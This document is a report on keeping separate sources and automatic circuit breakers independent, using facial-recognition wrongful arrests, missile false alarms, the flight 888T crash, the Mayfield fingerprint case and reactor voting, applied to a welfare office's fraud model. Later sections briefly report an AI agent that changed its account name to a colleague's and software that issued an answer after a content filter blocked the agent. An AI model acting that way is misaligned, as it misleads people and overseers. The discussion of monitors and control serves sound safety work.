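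The teams with a central coordinator came closer to this arrangement. Their agents had no direct contact with each other, and the coordinator checked their work before combining it. They amplified errors less than any other team, including those with a coordinator whose agents could also talk directly. However, the coordinator worked in several rounds and could have passed one agent's mistake to another. Kim and colleagues did not test teams whose agents sealed their first judgements before comparing them, so their results support checking and comparing outputs but do not prove that sealing judgements first works best.

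If both assessors took the same error from the wage record, comparing their judgements will not reveal it, but the housing officer, who knows about the payroll change, might notice it. The office should therefore allow discussion after it has locked the first judgements, including on some cases where the assessors agree. It can then check the judgements made before and after discussion against each claim's eventual outcome to see whether discussion corrected more errors than it spread.

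## Separate sources in policing, missile warning, aircraft and forensic work

Police forces, missile-warning centres, airlines and forensic laboratories all use separate checks to avoid acting on one mistaken source. Court records and official investigations describe four cases in which those checks failed or nearly failed. These are selected cases, known because something went wrong, so they can show how checks lose their independence but not how often checks fail.

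### The Robert Williams line-up

In October 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that helped Robert Williams sue the city, describes the police investigation. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the state police. Facial recognition software returned a possible match to an expired driving licence photo of Williams. Detroit police put his photo in a line-up, and the person who viewed it picked him. Williams had been nowhere near the store at the time of the theft, but in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours.

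The match and the line-up both relied on the store's video, although they looked like separate findings. The security contractor who picked Williams had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from that video.

The psychologist Kovera (2023) reviewed the identification at the request of Williams's legal team and lists ten problems with it in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*. The contractor already knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect. She kept a still from the video in view while she looked at the six photos, and she took seven minutes to choose. The lead detective, who knew which photo showed Williams, stayed in the room.

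Kovera cites experiments that show how easily people pick the wrong face. In one, participants compared a person standing in front of them with ten photos. When none of the photos showed that person, 37.8% still picked one. In another, students who had watched a staged act of vandalism viewed a live line-up without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% picked someone, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be.

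Several witnesses can also agree on the wrong person. In the Innocence Project's database of people cleared by DNA, more than one witness picked the same innocent suspect in 32% of the cases with mistaken identifications.

### Why a lookalike weakens a line-up

A real eyewitness remembers the crime, which face-recognition software cannot do. But the software searches a large database for the face most like the one in the picture. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to produce a false match, a database of five million people contains about 50 lookalikes. A line-up then tests for the same resemblance that made the person a suspect.

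Suppose the evidence so far gives a 20% chance that the suspect is the thief, and a witness would pick the real thief 60% of the time. The value of the witness's choice depends on how police found the suspect.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is the thief once picked |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his appearance | 5% | 75% |
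| A search for faces like the thief's | 40% | 27% |

These percentages are invented, but the difference would remain with other plausible figures. The line-up is worth much less as evidence than it seems, though unlike a copied report it still has some value, because the witness may remember something the picture didn't show.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows that using a real eyewitness does not solve the problem. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Michigan Public (2025) reports that police ran video from a petrol station through facial recognition software and put a file photo of Woodruff in a line-up, where the victim picked her. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, the lead detective knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant but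 did not ask them about it.

Detroit's police chief said that using the matched photo was like putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup" and that it broke department policy. The department says in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that the policy it created after the Williams case included three independent sign-offs. Additional sign-offs give little protection if everyone who signs relies on the same match.

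### The 2024 settlement

Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and accepted new police rules. The rules are enforceable for four years under the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

| In the Williams investigation | Under the settlement |
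|---|---|
| The viewer had only watched the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up |
| She knew about the match and held a still | Police may not mention the match or show other images of the suspect |
| The lead detective stayed in the room | An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is shows the photos one at a time |
| The match was the reason for the line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that separate, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
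| The photo came from the face search | The line-up may not contain an image from a face search |
| Police relied on the match and the line-up for an arrest warrant | An arrest needs further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The bar on arrests is the most important rule because it applies even when police run the line-up perfectly. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls a line-up based on a match alone "rigged", because the computer has already picked someone who looks like the offender.

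Examiners must also report how many other photos of the matched person were in the database. If the software returned one old photo of a man but not four others of him, that counts against the match. The official form includes a warning that every result is false when the offender has no photo in the database.

Under the new rules, a second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match before investigators receive it. This check may still be weaker than it looks, because the rules do not require either reviewer to judge the images before learning the first examiner's choice.

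The settlement has greatly reduced the use of facial recognition. According to BridgeDetroit, police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead. With so few searches, it is hard to tell how well the line-up rules work. The department has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so it is also unknown how many cases have gone unsolved or been delayed because police use it less.

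The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match, going back to 2017. Police had to tell the prosecutor if they had only a match, or only a match and a line-up. The department said it had finished the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

### Wrongful arrests in other cities

Detroit's rules do not bind other police forces. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes her complaint, which alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a match from Clearview AI without corroborating it. She spent almost six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. By the time she was released, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

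Police in neighbouring West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. That account also comes from Lipps's complaint, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If it is accurate, two departments had the same match, but only one required a second source. The article also quotes a count of at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match. The true number could be higher, because defendants do not always learn that police used the software.

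Robert Dillon sued several Florida police officers and agencies in June 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, he lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place and had never been to that city. In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed he had not been at the bank. Evidence of each suspect's location would have been a separate source because it does not depend on his appearance.

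Separate evidence is useful only if officers give it weight. In Reno in 2023, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photo. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected him of conspiring with staff at the motor vehicles department and arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

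Warnings on match reports haven't ended wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known cases, police had received a warning about relying on a match but arrested an innocent person anyway.

US courts have started to distinguish a face recognition match alone from one supported by a line-up. In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue but did not decide it.

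Woodruff lost her case when Levy (2025), in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled for the officer who had prepared the warrant. Michigan Public reports that the judge found Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The victim's choice therefore mattered, even though the software had selected the lookalike. Detroit's present rules would not allow an arrest based only on the software's match and the victim's choice.

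### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Missile warning uses a stronger form of separation called dual phenomenology, in which two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects should confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile in flight. Sunlight reflected from clouds might falsely trigger a heat sensor, but it would not produce a radar echo.

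Confirmation takes time because radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon. For an intercontinental missile, that may be ten minutes or more into a flight of about half an hour. Requiring the sources to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack, just as it would make the welfare office miss more fraud.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which provides missile warning for the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet attack. Staff had been testing software, and data from a simulated attack had reached the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* links this alarm to a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. He was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

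Having two kinds of sensor did not prevent this alarm, because the fault was in the computers that processed reports from both. A realistic simulation can include matching satellite and radar reports, so their agreement on the screen would not prove that an attack was real. Officers resolved the alarm by contacting the sensor sites directly and learning that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected an attack.

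On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles. The count soon jumped to 200, while screens at other command centres showed no attack. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The sensors still detected no missiles, and officers called off the alert. A similar false warning followed three days later.

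GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony by the audit agency of the US Congress, attributes the false warnings to a faulty chip and lax testing. NORAD's communications equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some zeros to twos. The altered messages still had a valid format, so, like the welfare office's wrong flags, they gave no sign of an error.

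GAO had warned about the computers before these alarms. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes an upgrade programme that had suffered delays, rising costs and inadequate performance. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first alarm.

Staff could respond quickly in June because starting engines did not commit anyone to an attack. They could prepare the bombers while they checked the sensors. According to a memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the automated system might produce misleading signs of an attack, but that there was "no chance" of irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information. Brown had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but an opinion article in Warrior Maven cites a 1980 Senate report that found officials had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest of the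 warning system's emergency meetings.

The outcome supports checking the original sensors but does not prove that the margin was safe. Another government might have seen American bombers preparing to take off and responded before learning why.

NORAD later moved software testing to a separate facility and improved error checks on its messages. GAO later testified that there were also new backup systems, but that false events had not stopped. It criticised differences in how NORAD's computers and those at other command centres processed data. These can cause confusion because the same sensor report may appear differently on two screens. But a difference between screens can also reveal a fault, as it did in June 1980.

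### The frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off southern France. XL Airways Germany was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was testing its systems. All seven people aboard died. *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010) is the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

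The accident involved sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320 has three of these sensors, and its flight-control computers reject a reading that differs too much from the other two.

Suppose the true angle is 16 degrees, and a frozen sensor stays at 4 degrees.

| Sensors frozen | Readings | What the computers accept |
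|---|---|---|
| One | 4, 16 and 16 degrees | 16 degrees, which is correct |
| Two | 4, 4 and 16 degrees | 4 degrees, which is wrong |

The numbers are illustrative, but flight 888T lost its protection in this way. At about 32,000 feet, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third sensor.

FlightGlobal reports that the common cause occurred three days earlier, when a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without covering the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and later froze at cruising altitude. If each sensor had failed independently on one flight in 10,000, two of the three would have failed together on about three flights in 100 million. That calculation does not apply to sensors rinsed together, because their failures are no longer independent.

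The pilots did not know that the sensors had frozen. At about 3,000 feet, they slowed the aircraft to show that its automatic protection would prevent a stall. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) says they were "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. They kept slowing down because they expected the protection to activate, but it depended on readings from the frozen sensors.

A stall warning did sound. It almost certainly relied on the third sensor, because the other two were frozen at a normal cruising angle. By the time it sounded, the aircraft was flying very slowly, and the automatic trim system had moved the tail's horizontal surface to a strongly nose-up position. When the pilots applied full power, the nose rose further, and they could not regain control before the aircraft hit the sea.

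A fourth sensor of the same type might also have frozen. The aircraft's speed was a better independent check, because the crew could calculate the lowest safe speed from the aircraft's weight. They could then have agreed to abandon the demonstration at a fixed speed, whether or not the protection had activated. Doing the demonstration much higher would have given them more time to recover from a mistake.

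A computer could also have checked for frozen sensors, since their positions stayed the same while the aircraft descended, turned and slowed down. The welfare office could use a similar check on its wage feed. If wages for thousands of claimants never change from month to month, the data is suspicious even if two files agree.

Flight Safety Foundation notes that the investigators also cited the crew's lack of training and experience in this kind of test flight, so the sensors alone do not explain the crash. But the pilots were relying on a protection that could not warn them that it had failed, because its sensors seemed to agree.

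### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images to the FBI, which searched its database. An FBI examiner matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues confirmed the match. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and secretly held him as a material witness for two weeks.

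The FBI's rules required a second examiner to verify a fingerprint identification but allowed that examiner to know the first result. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how a mistaken identification passed verification. An international panel of fingerprint experts concluded that knowing the first examiner's opinion had "tainted" the later examinations.

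An expert for the defence then confirmed the FBI's match, becoming the fourth person to identify the wrong man, according to *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a presentation by the FBI examiner Gische. The defence expert worked outside the FBI and had no obvious reason to support its case.

Shared knowledge of the earlier result was probably not the only reason for the mistake. The FBI had searched the prints of tens of millions of people, and such a search selects the closest lookalikes, just as a face search does. Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one on the bag. The FBI examiners also let features in his clear print influence how they read the unclear one. An examiner who knew nothing of the first opinion could still have made the same mistake.

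In April, before Mayfield's arrest, Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison with his print was negative. The FBI did not withdraw its identification, and some examiners tried to persuade the Spanish laboratory that the match was correct. In May, Spanish police matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield went free.

The Spanish laboratory was more independent than the FBI's verifiers because it did its own analysis and could compare the print with different suspects. The FBI tried to explain away the laboratory's disagreement, although it was the best evidence that the FBI examiners had made a mistake.

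After the Mayfield case, the FBI planned blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion. The plan included decoys, pairs of prints that do not match, to keep verifiers from guessing the first result. Unflagged claims in a second assessor's queue would serve the same purpose at the welfare office. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought the reforms would improve the FBI's work but found that some did not fully address the problems in the case.

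By 2011, the FBI was using blind verification in certain cases, including those with a single identification, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. Mayfield's case was of this kind, because a single print connected him to the bag. The FBI also required examiners to document their analysis of the crime-scene print separately from the comparison. Like linear sequential unmasking, this addresses the risk that one print will influence how an examiner interprets the other.

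Blind verification takes more examiner time, especially if the work includes decoys. Using it only for certain cases saves time, but verifiers in the other cases may still know the first examiner's answer.

### Which kinds of separation held up

| Case | Intended separation | What the checks shared | When the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Software match and human choice | The same video and the same resemblance | After the arrest |
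| Missile warnings | Satellites and radars | Computers and communications equipment | Within minutes, before any irreversible step |
| Flight 888T | Three separate sensors | A rinse with water | After the crash |
| Mayfield | Several examiners | A known first result and an unusually similar print | After about two weeks in custody |

Separation by sensor type worked best in missile warning, but only because officers could bypass the shared computers and ask the sensor sites what each kind of sensor had detected. Physical separation was weaker on flight 888T, an A320. Three sensors protect an aircraft if one fails, but these were the same type and had gone through the same rinse. The aircraft's computers also discarded the reading that disagreed with the others.

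Procedural separation failed in Detroit and at the FBI for different reasons. The FBI's verification rule did not hide the first result from the verifier. In Detroit's Woodruff case, officers broke the rule against using the matched photo, according to the police chief. The 2024 settlement is stronger because it requires a supervisor to check for separate evidence before a line-up and lets a federal court enforce the rules.

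Lack of time does not explain most of these failures. Detroit police had 15 months between the theft and the arrest, including almost six after the line-up. The FBI had about seven weeks between identifying Mayfield and arresting him. NORAD had only minutes, yet its staff checked the original sources because they had direct lines to the sensor sites and knew whom to call.

Pilots could not have inspected the frozen sensors in flight, but covering them before the rinse would have taken little time. So the best time for a check may be long before the decision. The welfare office could test the wage feed before scoring claims and give caseworkers a direct contact at each large employer.

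The Williams and Mayfield cases also show that a record of sources should include how a person became a suspect. If the welfare office's model selects claimants whose spending looks too high for their declared wages, a caseworker who confirms that the spending looks high has mostly repeated the model's check. Calling the employer about the wages is more useful, because the employer's answer does not depend on the claimant's spending.

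## Running both controls together and testing them

A circuit breaker works only if the evidence that opens it is free of the fault, and the welfare office needs provenance records to identify that evidence. An audit can expose the faulty wage feed by checking against payslips, which employers issue, but not by checking against the office's own wage file, which came through the feed.

Recall depends on the same records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents record their evidence, finds that most current systems focus on detecting or blocking problems. Repairing the damage also takes records that link each piece of evidence to the memories and actions that relied on it.

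Provenance records prevent errors only if something acts on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample contained only failures, the study doesn't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

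The message-screening software of Xie and colleagues combines the two controls, because claims it passes on with a warning can't support later claims. The welfare office can do something similar. When the breaker opens and staff trace the fault to a wage file, they mark that file as suspect, and the program that counts evidence roots then excludes it.

### Four channels in a reactor

Nuclear reactors combine separated evidence with an automatic shutdown. A protection system monitors conditions such as the water level and inserts control rods to stop the nuclear reaction if something goes wrong. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, describes a protection system divided into four parts, each with its own sensors, trip logic and actuators. The manufacturer Hitachi describes a similar system with four electrically and physically isolated modules,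 which shuts the reactor down when two of the four signal a shutdown.

Suppose each channel fails to respond on 1% of the occasions when the reactor needs it, and the channels fail independently. If two must agree, the reactor fails to trip only when at least three channels fail:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or 4 in a million.

Suppose each channel also gives a false signal 1% of the time. The choice of voting rule then trades missed trips against false ones.

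| Channels that must agree | Chance of failing to trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 0.06% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.06% | 4 in a million |
| 4 of 4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common layout, with two sensors in channel A and two in channel B. The reactor shuts down if at least one sensor in each channel signals for a shutdown, so one bad sensor can't cause a shutdown, and staff can test sensors while the reactor runs. But two failures in the same channel prevent a shutdown. With the same 1% failure rate, that happens about 2 times in 10,000, fifty times as often as when any two of the four sensors can trigger a shutdown.

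These figures all assume that the channels fail independently. If one in ten of each channel's failures affects all four at once, each channel still fails 1% of the time, but all four fail together 0.1% of the time. The chance of failing to trip rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly 250 times the earlier figure. Independent failures now contribute only about 3 in a million, so adding a fifth or sixth channel would make almost no difference.

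A shared fraction of one in ten is realistic. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on simultaneous failures, gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and more when components share their environment, design or maintenance. A fraction of 1% would give about 1 missed trip in 10,000, and a fraction of 50% about 1 in 200.

Software makes shared failures more likely to matter. In older analogue systems, engineers could usually assume that shared failures came from slow processes such as corrosion, according to a report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They can't assume this about software, because four copies of one program can fail on the same input at the same moment. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests using channels that measure different physical quantities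 or rely on different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

The part that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the chance of a system failure as

v + (1 − v) × Φ,

where v is the chance that the vote counter fails and Φ is the chance that too many voters do. If a single counter failed once in 1,000 times, even four perfect channels would leave the reactor unprotected that often. The four-part design reduces this risk by giving each part its own trip logic.

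Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting with three AI models that read chemical hazard codes from saved web pages. The majority vote was wrong in 1 of 90 runs, compared with none of 90 for the best model, 7 of 87 for the middle one and 30 of 90 for the weakest. The test covered only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote was better or worse than the best model. They calculated that a vote counter that failed 5% of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the middle model.

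The welfare office should copy the separation but not the two-of-four rule. A reactor's four channels measure the same thing, so any two can confirm a problem. The office's signals measure different things, and some faults show up in only one of them. For example, the fault that replaces correct flags with wrong ones leaves the daily count at 495, so a rule that required both the count and the audit to show a problem would never trip.

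### The faulty day from start to finish

Suppose the office scores claims evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. A flag suspends the claimant's payment at once, but debt recovery and the notices to the tax and housing offices wait until staff have audited the day's flags.

At 9 a.m., the wage feed delivers a complete file on time, but some of its figures are wrong. The model flags about 121 claims an hour instead of 62. At 1:57 p.m., the count reaches 600 and the breaker opens. By then, the office has suspended about 250 fraudulent claims and 350 honest ones. The model keeps scoring claims, but the office holds the day's remaining 370 flags.

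Staff now check 20 random flags against payslips. As in the earlier example, about 12 are wrong, and about 10 of those share the same wage error. The staff mark the wage file as suspect and confirm that the previous day's file was sound, so the search can start at 9 a.m. that day.

The provenance records list every decision that used the suspect file. Staff temporarily restore all 600 payments and keep the other consequences on hold. They then rescore the day's claims with corrected wages, which removes about 475 flags, including those of 294 people in the group already sent. These people can keep their payments without further review.

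That leaves 306 sent flags and 189 held ones to check by hand. At 20 a day, staff need about 16 working days for the sent flags and 25 for all 495. Without a record of which decisions used the file, they would need 49 working days to review all 970. They restart the breaker in stages after a separate test of the repair.

| Controls in place | Wrong flags that take effect | Wrong consequences to undo |
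|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 2,280 |
| Provenance records only | 570 | 2,280 |
| Breaker, with all consequences immediate | 350 | 1,400 |
| Breaker, with debt recovery and notices waiting | 350 | 350 |

The records shorten the time people spend with a wrong decision against them and keep the suspect wage file from supporting a later finding, but they don't reduce any number in this table. The largest reduction comes from delaying three of the four consequences until after the audit.

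### When auditors read the same feed

Now suppose staff check the 20 flags against the wage file instead of payslips. The count still reaches 600 at 1:57 p.m., because it doesn't depend on the wages being right. But the 475 extra wrong flags all match the file, so staff would judge them correct. Even if staff recognise all 95 wrong flags that occur on an ordinary day, they will judge only 10% of the 970 flags to be wrong, compared with the usual 19%.

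The faulty day would look like one of the best days of the year. The chance of finding nine wrong flags in the sample would fall from 93% to about 1 in 20,000. Staff would probably record a false trip, close the breaker and release the 370 held flags. Debt recovery and the notices would follow, and the 570 wrong flags would lead to all 2,280 consequences. The restart test would also miss the fault if staff used the same file.

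A partial shortcut is nearly as harmful. If staff save time by checking half the sample against payslips and the other half against the wage file, the breaker has only about an 18% chance of tripping.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated the same problem with three reviewers who vote on whether to approve an unsafe action.

| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals when two must agree | Unsafe approvals when all three must agree |
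|---|---|---|
| Same model, one faulty source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, one faulty source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, three sources, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, three sources, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These reviewers were random processes, not AI models. He and Yu set the chance that each would accept a bad source and assumed that using different models gave no advantage. The table shows how a shared source can make a vote fail, but it isn't evidence of how real models behave. In the simulation, separating the sources also raised disagreement among reviewers from 26% to 91% of cases, which would give staff a useful warning.

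He and Yu also propose grading a group of reviewers by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough of them to approve an action. For three auditors who all use the wage file, that number is one. It stays at one if the office adds more such auditors without raising the number who must agree. If two of three auditors must agree and each uses a separate source, the number is two.

### Testing the controls

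The office needs tests because real faults may be rare, and without tests it might not learn that the breaker doesn't work until one occurs. Testing everything is unrealistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that full testing of agents' multi-step behaviour costs too much for most organisations. Planting a fault with a known answer costs less and tests the control directly.

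A good test covers every part of the system. The NRC's (2015) review plan for reactor trip systems applies to all equipment from the sensors to the devices that carry out the shutdown, including power sources and logic. The welfare office should likewise test everything from the wage feed to the payment system. It can test one signal at a time, as reactor staff do, so that the others continue to protect claimants.

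Staff can test both controls by injecting false flags. They create dummy claimants who receive no real money, then add enough wrong flags to exceed the circuit breaker's limit. For some of these flags, the wage file should show a wrong figure and the payslip the right one. If auditors confirm 18 of 20 such flags, they are probably reading the wage file, whatever the procedure requires.

He and Yu's benchmark uses the same idea with 120 tasks, such as deciding whether to delete a database. Each task has three sets of evidence, any one of which would be enough for a correct decision. In the 80 unsafe tasks, one set is false. For example, a monitoring service reports that a database is inactive while network and transaction records show that people are using it. Comparing the use of different models with the use of different sources would show which helps more. He and Yu published the tasks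 without results from real models.

**Hidden duplicate sources.** Staff retype a bank statement from a dummy file as a letter, leave out its origin and add the letter to the file. The program that counts roots (original sources) should not treat the letter as new evidence. The test should also include similarly worded documents from different sources, because otherwise a program that merged everything would pass.

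In a recall drill, staff place 50 marked dummy entries in the tax and housing files, with those offices' agreement, and then declare an old wage file faulty. They measure how long the offices take to correct every entry, including copies. If the offices correct 46 entries in two days and the last one after nine, the time to full recall is nine days.

There is little experience to build on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found no work that measured performance against a recovery-time target and no long-term study of a deployed system. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that recovery has to separate internal records, which a system can rebuild, from outside effects, which need some other remedy.

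A drill should test restoring both the agent's state and anything it changed in other systems. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent couldn't find a colleague in a chat system, so it changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent its question to the wrong person and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. Restoring the agent's own state to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

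Staff practise a staged restart with a repair that fixes only part of the fault. The first sample will often miss the remaining errors, so the drill should continue until staff notice them or the last hold ends. Staff should also check what leaves the system while the breaker is open, to make sure that no held flag reaches the payment system marked "complete". In 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

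Before releasing each model update, staff can run the old and new versions on last month's claims and check 100 flags from each. Suppose an update raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 2% without finding more fraud. The model would then flag 590 claims a day, just under the limit of 600, and 32% of its flags would be wrong. The daily audit would trip on only about one day in six, but the comparison should reveal about 32 wrong flags from the new version and 19 from the old. Staff should also remeasure how often the office's two checks fail together, as Ghanem recommends.

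Passing these tests is limited evidence that a control is reliable. A breaker that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the office would need about 300 consecutive passes, or 25 years of monthly drills. Showing that the rate is below 4 in a million would take about 750,000. Drills can reveal a broken control, but to claim very high reliability, the office would also need to look for parts the two controls share.

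### Measures to report

The office can report five measures for each real fault or drill.

| Measure | How to count it | Faulty day with payslip audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to trip | From the start of the fault until the breaker opens | 4 hours 57 minutes |
| Wrong decisions passed before the trip | Wrong flags that took effect | About 350 |
| False trips | Trips when nothing was wrong | None, with about three a year expected from the audit |
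| Time to full recall | From the trip until staff correct the last wrong decision sent | About 16 working days, if staff check sent flags first |
| Share of decisions resting on one root | Flags that the bank records don't also support | 66%, compared with 35% on an ordinary day |

In a drill, staff know exactly when the fault began, whereas after a real fault they may have to reconstruct the time. A low number of false trips can mislead, because a breaker that never opens has none. The office should therefore publish the number of false trips next to the share of planted faults that the breaker caught.

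The office can judge whether a second check is worth its cost by using what Nogueira and colleagues call redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent checks that an organisation actually gets. In the earlier example, the second check repeats 30 of the model's 95 wrong flags, whereas an independent check would repeat about 1. Acting only when both agree therefore removes 65 wrong flags instead of the expected 94, which gives a redundancy effectiveness of 69%.

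### Signs of a control that exists only on paper

Some warning signs are visible without a drill.

- The breaker sends an email, and the decisions continue until someone reads it.
- Nobody knows when it last opened, in a drill or in earnest.
- The team that runs the model can raise the threshold without anyone else's approval.
- Auditors use the same record as the model, or see its verdict before they form their own.
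- The log shows that a file left the office but not which claimants were in it.
- Reviewers have the power to overturn a flag but almost never do.
- The office has a recall plan but no list of contacts at the agencies that receive its flags.
- The stop runs on the same model as the decisions.

Ghanem explains that an attacker who compromises a shared model also compromises every check that runs on it, so the power to stop the system has to come from outside that model. A simple, separate program can open the breaker, but a named person should be responsible for the breaker's threshold.

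### Legal rules and official guidance

The EU AI Act is binding, but its obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on human oversight, gives the current start dates, set by an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. The obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, biometric identification and decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An EU welfare office that used a model to suspend benefits would probably fall under Annex III.

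Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a breaker that stops the system automatically. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist item on whether the system suspends itself when risk passes a set threshold, but this goes further than the law's wording.

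A person with a stop button may not use it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a person doesn't take a system out of that class if the person can't actually overturn its output.

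For remote biometric identification, Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't require the two people to use separate evidence, so two officers who compared the same blurry still with the same licence photo could arguably satisfy it and still repeat the error in the Williams case.

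Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists data poisoning and self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops among the risks Article 15 addresses. However, the rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after release. The welfare office's model doesn't learn from its flags, and its feedback loop runs through other offices' files and a caseworker, so the rule may not cover it.

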